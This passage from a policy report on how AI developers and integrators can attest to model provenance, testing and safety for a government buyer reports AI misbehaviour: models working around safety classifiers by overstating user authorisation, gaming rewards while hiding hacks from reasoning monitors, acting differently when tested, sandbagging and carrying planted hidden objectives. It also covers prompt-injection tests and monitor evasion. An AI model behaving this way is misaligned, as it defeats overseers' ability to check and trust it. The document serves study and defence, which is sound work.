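B should insist on pinning and test the model monthly, since both cost very little. If a test raises an alarm, B should repeat it and question A. Hardware reports are worth paying for if B fears deliberate tampering, but they shift its trust to the chip's maker, which is not a party to the contract and could certify a false key or make a design mistake. *Laminator* cites research from 2018 that extracted keys from Intel's protected areas, and anyone with such a key could sign a report for any model. Atlas does not cover physical attacks,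 which is a weakness when the suspected supplier keeps the machine in its own building. A's attestation should therefore name the chip and its firmware version, and B should check regularly whether the maker has revoked the chip's certificate.

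## Stating how the model was evaluated

Once the agency can confirm which files are used to process its requests, it will want to know how well they performed in testing. Two high-priority tasks in the generative AI profile cover testing. Under PW.8.1, a developer decides whether and how to test, and Booth and colleagues list six suitable forms of testing, including red teaming and penetration testing. Under PW.8.2, the developer designs and runs the tests, documents the results and records every issue it finds. It should test again whenever it retrains the model or adds data sources.

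As with the backdoor scan, Booth and colleagues leave the amount of testing to the developer's policy and set no pass mark, so one employee testing for an afternoon could satisfy both tasks. PW.4.4 separately requires Integrator B to test any model it acquires "thoroughly", but an assessor cannot check that standard either.

### What an evaluation claim has to state

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that a report on a test should let readers judge its quality and limits and, where feasible, let other testers repeat it. To meet that standard, a claim has to state six things:

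1. The exact configuration, including safeguards. Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Requests to Fable 5 first pass through classifiers, programs that flag risky topics. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a flagged request can be refused or go to an older, less capable model. Anthropic measured misbehaviour in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar. That is reasonable for the weights, but a customer gets the weights and the classifiers together.
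2. The test set, who wrote it and when, and whether the model could have seen it in training.
3. The effort spent on drawing out the model's abilities. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 91.7% of simple questions correctly when set to reason as long as possible, and 79.3% on a low setting. If B tests on the high setting and runs the assistant on the low one to save money, the score does not describe the product.
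4. The number of different prompts, the number of tries at each, and any other runs of the same test.
5. Who ran the test, who paid, and what access the testers had.
6. The failures, how the testers defined and detected them, and what the developer did about each.

### From "we red-teamed the model" to a claim a reviewer can repeat

The sentence "we red-teamed the model" leaves out all six. Developers' announcements are sometimes not much more specific. OpenAI says its evidence that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get past a model's safeguards, comes partly from "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". It was more precise about a test inspired by the Hugging Face break-in, reporting that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. Before an officer could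 sign that claim, it would need to include the number of cases and the safeguards that were active for Astra.

B's officer could sign something like this about the assistant, with invented details:

Integrator B paid Tester C to find out whether the assistant follows instructions hidden in a document. Annex 5 lists the weights, system prompt, filters and settings used in each test. Tester C had no access to the weights. It wrote 6,000 documents, each telling the assistant in different words to send text to an outside address, and showed none of them to Integrator B or Developer A before testing. A program counted any attempt to contact an outside address as a failure. From 16 to 20 March, Tester C ran 3,000 of the documents once each, and the assistant followed four. Two of its staff also spent 80 hours looking for other methods and found two. On 21 March, Integrator B added filter 2.1, which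 blocks the four documents and both methods. On 22 March, Tester C ran the other 3,000 documents once each with the filter on, and the assistant followed none. Neither company ran any other test of this kind. Integrator B will keep every document and answer for three years after delivery.

A reviewer can set up the same configuration and rerun a few hundred of the documents. She may not get identical answers, because models usually generate text with some randomness, but 20 failures in 300 would discredit the claim. She should also write some documents of her own.

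The second batch had to be new. B built the filter after seeing the six failures, so blocking those six again would show very little about other documents.

### Test questions in the training data

Tester C kept its documents secret because a model can score well on questions it has already seen, a problem researchers call contamination. Developer A's web crawl probably contains many public tests, some with their answers. If A's model would answer 70% of new questions correctly but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it would score 76%.

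A can search its 10 billion documents for the test questions before training, and its officer can attest to the search and to the number of documents removed. A search for matching text finds exact and lightly edited copies, but usually misses translations and paraphrases. A better option is to use questions written after 11 January, when A published the root of its dataset. If A trained only on that dataset, as its officer attests, the questions cannot have been in the pretraining data. A collected its fine-tuning examples separately, so the claim has to cover those too.

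Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 prompts and kept the other 432 private. Models rank almost exactly the same on the public prompts as on the full set, so outsiders can see what kind of prompt the test contains without being able to train on most of it. But testing a model over a network exposes the private prompts, because the tester has to send them to the developer's servers. The contract should therefore forbid the developer from keeping them or training on them.

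Secrecy also makes a test harder to repeat. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, summarises the Canadian institute's answer as "selective disclosure", which means describing a test's purpose and method while withholding sensitive material. In an attestation, the officer can treat the test set like any other confidential annex, giving its hash and showing the set only to the assessor.

### What no failures in 3,000 trials rules out

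In its last run, Tester C saw no failures in 3,000 documents. If the assistant fails on a share p of such documents, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 trials, the bound is about 0.1%. If the failure rate were any higher, Tester C would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

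| Independent trials, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Despite the clean run, the agency could therefore see about 1,000 failures a month if all of its million requests resemble the test documents. Few real documents contain hidden instructions, so this failure should be much rarer. A failure that any request could produce, such as an invented figure in a summary, could still occur about 1,000 times a month.

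Lowering the bound to ten failures a month would take 300,000 trials without a failure. At two minutes per answer, people would need 10,000 hours to grade them, so a program has to do it. If that program detects only half of the failures, the true bound is twice as high. Kelly and colleagues used an AI model as the grader and had a second model review the answers the first had marked wrong. About 3% of those might have been right. Supporting a claim of no failures instead requires checking a sample of the answers marked right.

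A developer can also get a clean result by repeating the test enough times. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a test of 3,000 documents will find no failures about 5% of the time. A company that ran 20 such tests would have a 64% chance of at least one clean result to report. This is why B's officer states that there were no other tests.

### Why real requests break the calculation

The formula assumes that repeated trials are independent, and *Humanity's First Exam* provides evidence that they are not. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 families of four closely related prompts, for example the same puzzle with different names or a slightly different picture. They ran each prompt six times on 18 models, then calculated how often a model succeeds on a single try and how often it would get all 16 answers right if it tried each prompt in a family four times. The top five models scored 96–98% on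 a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure.

The middle column below shows what the stricter score would be if every try were independent and had the same chance of success.

| Model | Single try | All 16 right, if tries were independent | All 16 right, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
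| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

The measured scores are well above those in the middle column because a model tends to fail the same prompt repeatedly while answering similar prompts correctly every time. In one family of four prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three prompts together had only 11 failures. A developer who had tested its model on only one of those three would probably have concluded that it could do the task.

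Suppose Tester C had reached 3,000 trials by running 100 documents 30 times each. In the worst case, the repeats would add no information, and the bound would be about 3%, the same as for 100 trials, or 30,000 failures in a million requests. Running 3,000 different documents once each is much better, though documents by the same few writers may still miss the same kinds of failure.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed, so the scores in the table are not failure rates for everyday use. They also counted refusals as failures. Without the refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0% on the stricter measure, so a claim has to state how it counts refusals. The researchers work at Google and used a Google model as the grader, which they acknowledge could introduce bias, although two OpenAI models scored highest.

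The formula also assumes that the test documents are a random sample of what users will send. On the stricter measure, the top nine models scored 83–97% on text and 64–89% on prompts with images. If 1% of the agency's requests include a scanned handwritten form and the assistant misreads a fifth of these forms, it will fail 2,000 times a month, even if it gets a perfect score on tests that include no such forms.

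Attackers don't pick documents at random, and one who finds a document that works can send it 5,000 times. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

B can fix part of this by testing on a random sample of the agency's own requests from a trial period, with the agency's permission. The bound then holds for ordinary use during that period. B should repeat the test as the requests change. For attacks, a failure rate is less informative than a description of how hard skilled people tried, which is why B's claim includes the 80 hours.

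### How much time and access outside testers get

In 2025, outside testers often had little time or independence. METR received an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before its release. Later that year, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 before publication, which was not a condition of METR's other reports. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

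System cards from 2026 still summarise outside tests briefly. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk from automated AI research as low and reports that METR's testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". A buyer can't tell how much weight to give that agreement without knowing how long METR tested and what it could see. The cards describe uncertainty better. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 falls short of helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons, but called that judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models. An officer could use similar wording in an attestation.

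Developers also decide who can test their models. Britain's institute tested Mythos 5, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic's own assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs of Mythos 5.1, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, and the company warned that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. It also cites earlier work that found that seeing only a model's inputs and outputs is not enough for many rigorous audits.

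Access improved in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups, with different terms:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert their developer's controls.
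- Transluce has six weeks on site to review the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

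OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but welcomes the choice of testers.

Mowshowitz quotes terms from Apollo Research that would be useful in B's contract. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research may report the refusal. An agency would learn a good deal from a list of the statements B's officer had refused to sign.

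Developer A's model is too modest to attract a four-month visit, so Tester C will more likely be a commercial firm that depends on B for its fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) addresses this risk by recommending that auditors disclose financial ties, choose their own measures, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. The agency could go further and pick the tester itself, with B still paying. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights before a review starts, so that the developer can't restrict them when a finding looks bad.

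Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising the whole assessment around the developer's claims, which testers then try to verify or falsify. A draft attestation is a list of such claims, so B should write it before Tester C begins.

### Trusting a score without seeing the model or the questions

A may refuse to hand its weights to a tester, and a tester may refuse to show A the questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run the test anyway, inside a trusted execution environment that neither side can look into:

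1. If the model is too large, the developer first loads it into the protected area in encrypted form, and a program there compresses it. The processor signs a record that links the hashes of the original and compressed versions.
2. The developer loads the encrypted model, and the tester loads the encrypted questions and grading program. The test runs, and the processor signs a record that links the hashes of the model, questions and grading program to one overall score. The record goes into a public log.
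3. When a customer later uses the model in a protected area, each answer comes with a signed record that it came from the model with that score.

The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud and used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. It ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language.

In the price table from Schnabl and colleagues, running the model on the prototype costs $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it costs on a graphics chip. They report a multiple of 21.7, but that is for ordinary processors without protection, and the protected area roughly doubles the cost. The prototype was also about 100 times slower, at 1.84 tokens a second.

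The cost is still small. Generating 3,000 answers of 500 tokens each with the prototype would cost $87 and take a little over nine days on one machine. A's model is nearly nine times as large, so the same test might cost about $760 if the price grew in proportion. Memory is the bigger obstacle, because even the compressed 35 GB version would not fit on the prototype's machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect protected graphics chips to cut the overhead to as little as five times. But A's full 140 GB model would probably need several chips working together, and in 2025 the protection could not cover that.

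Other gaps would remain even on faster hardware. Everyone has to trust the maker of the protected hardware, in this case Amazon. The record from the first step proves that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, while the uncompressed one on the graphics chip answered 58.9%. The signature does not improve the test, so an easy test produces an authentic but uninformative score. The agency would see only the overall score, not which questions the model failed. The design suits tests that a program can run and grade, and would be awkward for a test in which two people improvise attacks for 80 hours.

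Until protected hardware can hold A's full model, the assessor can get much of the benefit by using an offline machine on A's premises. She records the hash of her test set beforehand, checks the model's files against A's signed manifest, runs the test herself and wipes the machine before she leaves. This keeps A's weights secret from her and her questions secret from A, as long as neither of them has tampered with the machine.

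## What development records leave unknown about a model's behaviour

Even if an assessor checked every record described so far and found them all accurate, the agency would still like Integrator B's officer to sign one more statement: "The assistant will not follow instructions hidden in a document."

That is a behaviour claim about every request the agency will ever send. There is a four-step argument that no set of development records could establish it:

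1. A developer can specify the behaviour it wants, but training may produce something else.
2. Tests cover a tiny part of the possible inputs.
3. Training on one narrow subject can change behaviour on unrelated subjects, so testers can't safely limit themselves to the work the model is meant to do.
4. A model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

The argument succeeds against a claim that a model "will not" behave in a certain way. But some steps in the argument are weaker than others, so an officer could still sign narrower claims.

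### From a specification to a set of weights

If a programmer writes a rule that blocks messages to outside addresses, the program applies it every time, bugs aside. Developer A's engineers can write the same rule in a document and reward the model in training for answers that comply with it, but many different sets of weights would score equally well on the training examples and behave differently on other inputs.

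Anthropic trains its Claude models to fit a published description of their values, which it calls a constitution. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring still caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 100 of every million monitored completions (0.01%), and Anthropic judged that the model was only trying to finish the user's task.

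The weights file determines how likely the model is to give each possible answer to a request. Anyone with the file can run the model on one document and see how it responds. But a claim that the model "will not" do something covers all documents, and nobody has a method for proving such a claim about a model of this size.

### What a sample of tests can establish

No test can cover a noticeable share of possible documents, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ documents of 1,000 tokens each. B can still estimate the assistant's ordinary failure rate from a random sample of the agency's requests, just as a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people works about as well in a country of 300 million as in a city of 300,000. But even if the assistant didn't fail on any of 3,000 sampled requests, it could still be failing 1,000 times a month.

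Besides missing attacks and rare situations, sampling can't reveal behaviour that nobody has thought to measure. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any other current model over its written reasoning, the text a model produces while it works towards an answer. This control could help it hide something from a monitor. Nobody knew about it when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

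### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell to 47.4%. Betley's group called the effect emergent misalignment.

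Other researchers have reproduced this result. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI team trained models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, with 6,000 questions in each. Wrong advice in every field caused more misalignment than the insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones, and anyone skimming B's 40,000 fine-tuning examples would most likely overlook subtle errors. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in four model families, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen series.

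That experiment was small, with eight open-ended questions and 30 answers to each. The effect also varies a good deal between questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question, recorded before the harmful fine-tuning, could help predict how badly aligned its answer would be afterwards. So the damage is partly predictable for someone who has the earlier weights.

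### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

Dubiński and colleagues tested fine-tuning data that mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. These mixtures are more realistic, and they matter here because A's lawyers might object that nobody fine-tunes a product entirely on bad examples. The researchers asked the usual questions twice, once normally and once with a system prompt telling the model to put its answer into a Python template. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

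| Model | Normal questions, with up to 90% insecure code | Python template, 20% insecure code | Python template, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained under the template when only 5% of the examples were insecure code. For B, 5% would be 2,000 examples.

The trigger can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. GPT-4o trained on these recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as before on TruthfulQA. But when a user wrote "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

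Two common remedies for bad behaviour learned in training did not fully work. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model then passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the coding data. The second remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the behaviour seem acceptable there, to keep the model from carrying it over to other work. That instruction then triggered the bad behaviour, as did harmless instructions of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning.

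Dubiński and colleagues call their experiments small-scale and artificial, but still think the remedies are worth using because they reduce misbehaviour overall. The results show why B should run its tests in the exact format the product uses. If the assistant returns every summary in a template so that other software can read it, a test in plain conversation could miss the problem.

Development records also have a use that is missing from the four-step argument. An assessor who knew about the fish recipes would ask the model about fishing. If A used inoculation prompts, B needs to see them, because B writes the assistant's system prompt and could reproduce a trigger by accident. But B could not learn from the records how often the model misbehaves, because on some questions adding more insecure code to the mixture reduced the misalignment.

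### What auditing games have found

An auditing game measures how well investigators can find such problems. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to identify it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game in 2025 with a model that secretly pursued reward hacking, which means earning high scores in ways its trainers did not intend. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, and the team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data.

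One team's failure is weak evidence, but a later game had a similar result. In December 2025, UK AISI published the results of testing ten ways to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Investigators who could only send requests to the models and read the answers could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging.

Games with human teams are hard to repeat, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the teams with an AI agent. They trained 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, into separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which is the same size as A's model. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which made 56 models, and trained all of them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. A run counted as a success if any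 guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool drops the chat format and has a second model write many opening passages for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read the suspect model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

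A government buyer should be particularly worried by one hidden behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic employees and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this. The agent found it in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models once it had a tool that made them write the user's side of the conversation, because these models kept inventing users from Anthropic. A model that treated one agency's documents differently could likewise look normal to Tester C.

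That tool worked by extracting traces of the training data from the model, but A could show an assessor the data itself. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test how much this would help, but their results and the game run by Marks's group together suggest that an audit with A's records would find more than one without them.

A real audit could succeed more or less often than this agent did. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better. But behaviours that researchers plant through narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that emerge gradually during normal training, and the agent knew there was something to find. B's officer could attest that an auditor looked for hidden behaviours, and state how many planted ones the same auditor found in altered copies of the model, but couldn't attest that the model has no hidden objective.

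### Models that recognise a test

A good audit may still mislead if the model behaves better when it recognises that it is being audited. In Anthropic's automated audits, awareness of being in a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. The percentages count transcripts that scored 6 or more.

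These numbers come from the Mythos 5.2 system card, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes and criticises. The card gives little or no indication of whether evaluation awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Under Claude's constitution, the model should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but a buyer can't tell from the 43% figure how far the model departs from that.

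In a small outside experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, and Fable 5.1's from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one artificial task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If it holds up, a tester whose task was recognisably a test could report a cheating rate about a fifth of the true one. The difference between the two versions is also a reason not to carry test results over from one release to the next.

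Test recognition is a much smaller problem for B's ordinary work. If B replays real agency requests through the same system, nothing in the requests distinguishes the test from normal use. The problem is greater for staged situations, such as leaving a password where the assistant can find it, which testers have to stage because they are rare and dangerous. For these tests, the attestation should report results with and without a line announcing the test. A large gap would show that the model's behaviour depends on whether it believes someone is testing it. A small gap would be only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised the test without the line.

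### A fact about training that changes how to read the tests

The best reply to the four-step argument is that interpreting test results requires some facts about development that the tests can't reveal. Outside evaluators already depend on such facts. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one research task and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview.

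Google published a striking case in October. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Many developers use a second model to read such reasoning and look for signs of misbehaviour, so it matters whether the reasoning is candid. Cheng quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, and three things changed over the course of training:

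- Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number the model did not mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about level. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Google gave the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

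A buyer who tested that model by reading its reasoning would have seen far fewer mentions of cheating late in training than early on, and would probably have concluded that the model had improved. Knowing about the penalty would have led the buyer to the opposite conclusion. Without knowing about it, a careful tester could still have found unmentioned hacks by examining the solutions, as Google did, but only on tasks where a hack leaves visible evidence, and would not have known why the reasoning didn't mention them.

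### Drafting a claim about the penalty

This is a strong reason to include "no such penalty was applied" in an attestation, at least if the model reasons in writing and someone relies on reading that reasoning. The fact is easy for A to record and important to B's monitoring, and B has no good way to discover it alone. A drafter has to add the item because the generative AI profile predates the common practice of training models to reason at length.

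The sentence needs rewriting, though. Google's penalty was an accident, so an officer who merely asked the engineers whether they had penalised the reasoning might have signed a false statement in good faith. The claim should instead describe what the scoring programs could read. It should also admit a gap, because A trained on text from other companies' models, and those companies may have penalised their models' reasoning. With invented details, it could read:

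> From 25 January to 19 February, Developer A trained release 1.0 by reinforcement learning with the 14 scoring programs listed in Annex 7. The training system removed the model's written reasoning from each answer before passing the answer to those programs. From 3 to 5 February, a configuration error let program 9 read the reasoning. Developer A discarded the training from those days and resumed from the weights it had saved on 2 February. Developer A does not know how other companies trained the models named in Annex 2. It will keep every input to the scoring programs for three years after delivery.

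The assessor can search the stored inputs for passages of reasoning, and one passage from outside those three days would make the claim false. The claim does not prove that the reasoning is candid. Rewarding only the final answers may still affect how a model writes its reasoning, and some models can control what they write there when they have an incentive to. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at this, which it took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 UK AISI report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. If written reasoning stops being useful to monitors, the claim will lose most of its value.

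### Whether attestations make anyone safer

A sceptic could still argue that attestations do more harm than good, because a contracting officer who receives ten signed pages of hashes, dates and percentages may well conclude that someone has checked how the assistant behaves. Dubiński and colleagues use the phrase "false confidence" about models that pass safety tests after extra training but still misbehave in certain contexts, and a signature could add to that confidence. The danger seems real, and it depends heavily on how the attestation is drafted. A sentence such as "These results do not rule out a backdoor in the model" is easy to include, and an agency can require one next to every test result, though it can't ensure that busy officials will read it.

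The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of a model, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it and for what. On this view, an agency learns more from examining how B deploys the assistant than from studying how A trained it. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, likewise see controlling a system's permissions and the actions its surroundings make possible as a promising way to limit the harm it can do.

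The deployment view is very persuasive for hidden instructions that tell the assistant to send text to an outside address. If B runs the assistant on a machine with no route to the internet, the text can't leave over the internet, whatever the weights contain, and an assessor can test the connection in minutes. Anthropic also reports that safety instructions in the system prompt on its website improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests.

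Deployment controls do little about harm done through permitted channels. For example, an AI assistant that leaves an important objection out of a summary has used only the permissions it needs for its job. Isolation can also fail, as OpenAI found when agents in separate sandboxes used a shared service to communicate.

A third view is that process claims are a necessary part of a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use). Anthropic (2025) made such an argument in a pilot risk report. One of its main claims was that the model lacked consistent dangerous goals. The company supported this claim with an alignment audit and monitoring, then relied partly on evidence from its training methods to assess whether deception could have distorted the findings.

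A safety case for B's assistant could combine the evidence in a similar way. B would hardly need A's training records to argue that agency text will not reach outsiders, because it would start with the assistant's lack of an internet connection. To argue that summaries are honest, B would rely on tests and on a monitor that reads the assistant's reasoning. B would then have to show that A had not trained on the test questions or penalised the reasoning, and only A's records can support those claims.

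Development records are therefore not necessary in every case, but they seem necessary wherever the argument depends on tests or monitors that training could have undermined. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that risks now emerge earlier, during development, before a buyer's deployment controls are in place. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* counts investigating incidents as part of oversight, along with auditing before deployment and monitoring in use. Investigators need the same records.

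The table sorts claims about A's model and B's assistant by how far an assessor with full access to the records could check them today.

| Claim | Checkable today? | What the assessor can do, and what she can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| B's server holds the files in the signed manifest | Yes | Hash the files during a visit |
| Two people approved every large transfer from the weights store | Yes | Compare the transfer log with the approvals |
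| A ran its poisoning filter on every document | Yes | Read the filtering log and rerun a sample |
| The filter caught 930 of 1,000 planted documents | Yes | Repeat the test, preferably with her own documents |
| The assistant followed none of 3,000 test documents | Yes | Rerun a few hundred of them in the same configuration |
| The assistant has no route to the internet | Yes | Inspect the network and try to send something |
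| A trained on the listed dataset and nothing else | Partly | Replay some segments; small secret additions could escape her |
| 76% of the tokens came directly from their original source | Partly | Sample the source records; she can't check them all |
| No scoring program read the model's reasoning | Partly | Search the stored inputs; she can't see how other companies trained the models whose text A used |
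| The assistant fails on fewer than 0.1% of ordinary requests | Partly | Test a random sample of real requests; attacks and later changes in use fall outside it |
| The weights are safe from criminal groups | Partly | Check the measures and hire attackers; a better attacker might still succeed |
| The model has no backdoor | No | Scan for known kinds; no scan covers every trigger |
| The model has no hidden objective | No | Commission an audit; audits miss many planted behaviours |
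| Fine-tuning changed nothing outside document work | No | Test other subjects and formats; the trigger may be one she doesn't try |
| The model behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it | No | Compare results with and without an announcement; the model may recognise both as tests |
| The written reasoning gives the real reasons for each answer | No | Look for contradictions between reasoning and actions; consistent reasoning may still omit something |
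| The assistant will never follow hidden instructions | No | Estimate a failure rate; "never" covers requests that nobody has written yet |

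## Who attests for an open-weight or third-party base model

An assessor with all of Developer A's records can check much of what A's officer signs. Integrator B, which sells the assistant, has less evidence, and how much less depends on how it got the model. B might rent A's model over a network, license the weights, or download a free model from another publisher it has never dealt with. In every case, the agency will ask B for an attestation because its contract is with B.

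### How the Common Form divided responsibility

For ordinary software, the company that sold the finished product signed the attestation form. CISA already exempted software that agencies write themselves and software that anyone can obtain for free. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the final version added an exemption for "third-party open source and proprietary components" inside the finished product. The company still had to make a good-faith effort to keep its supply chain trustworthy and to record where components came from, so it was responsible for choosing and tracking components but not for how others had built them.

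That division works reasonably well for a software library. Anyone can read an open-source library's code, public databases list its known flaws by version, and a producer can often replace a bad version in an afternoon. None of this is true of a base model, which makes up nearly the whole product. B fine-tuned A's model on 40,000 examples. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 40 million tokens, or 0.0004% of the 10 trillion A trained on. If A's weights are an exempt component, B attests only to how it handled the fine-tuning data and how it chose A's model. If an agency downloads a free model and runs it itself, nobody signs an attestation.

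### What the NIST profile asks of an integrator

Booth and colleagues suggest an agreement that divides up the tasks, and under PO.1.3 they recommend that a company tell its suppliers of commercial components what it requires, including for the security of model development. Both steps need a supplier who will talk to B, and the publisher of a free model may not respond.

PW.4.4 applies whether or not anyone answers. It is a high-priority task with two recommendations:

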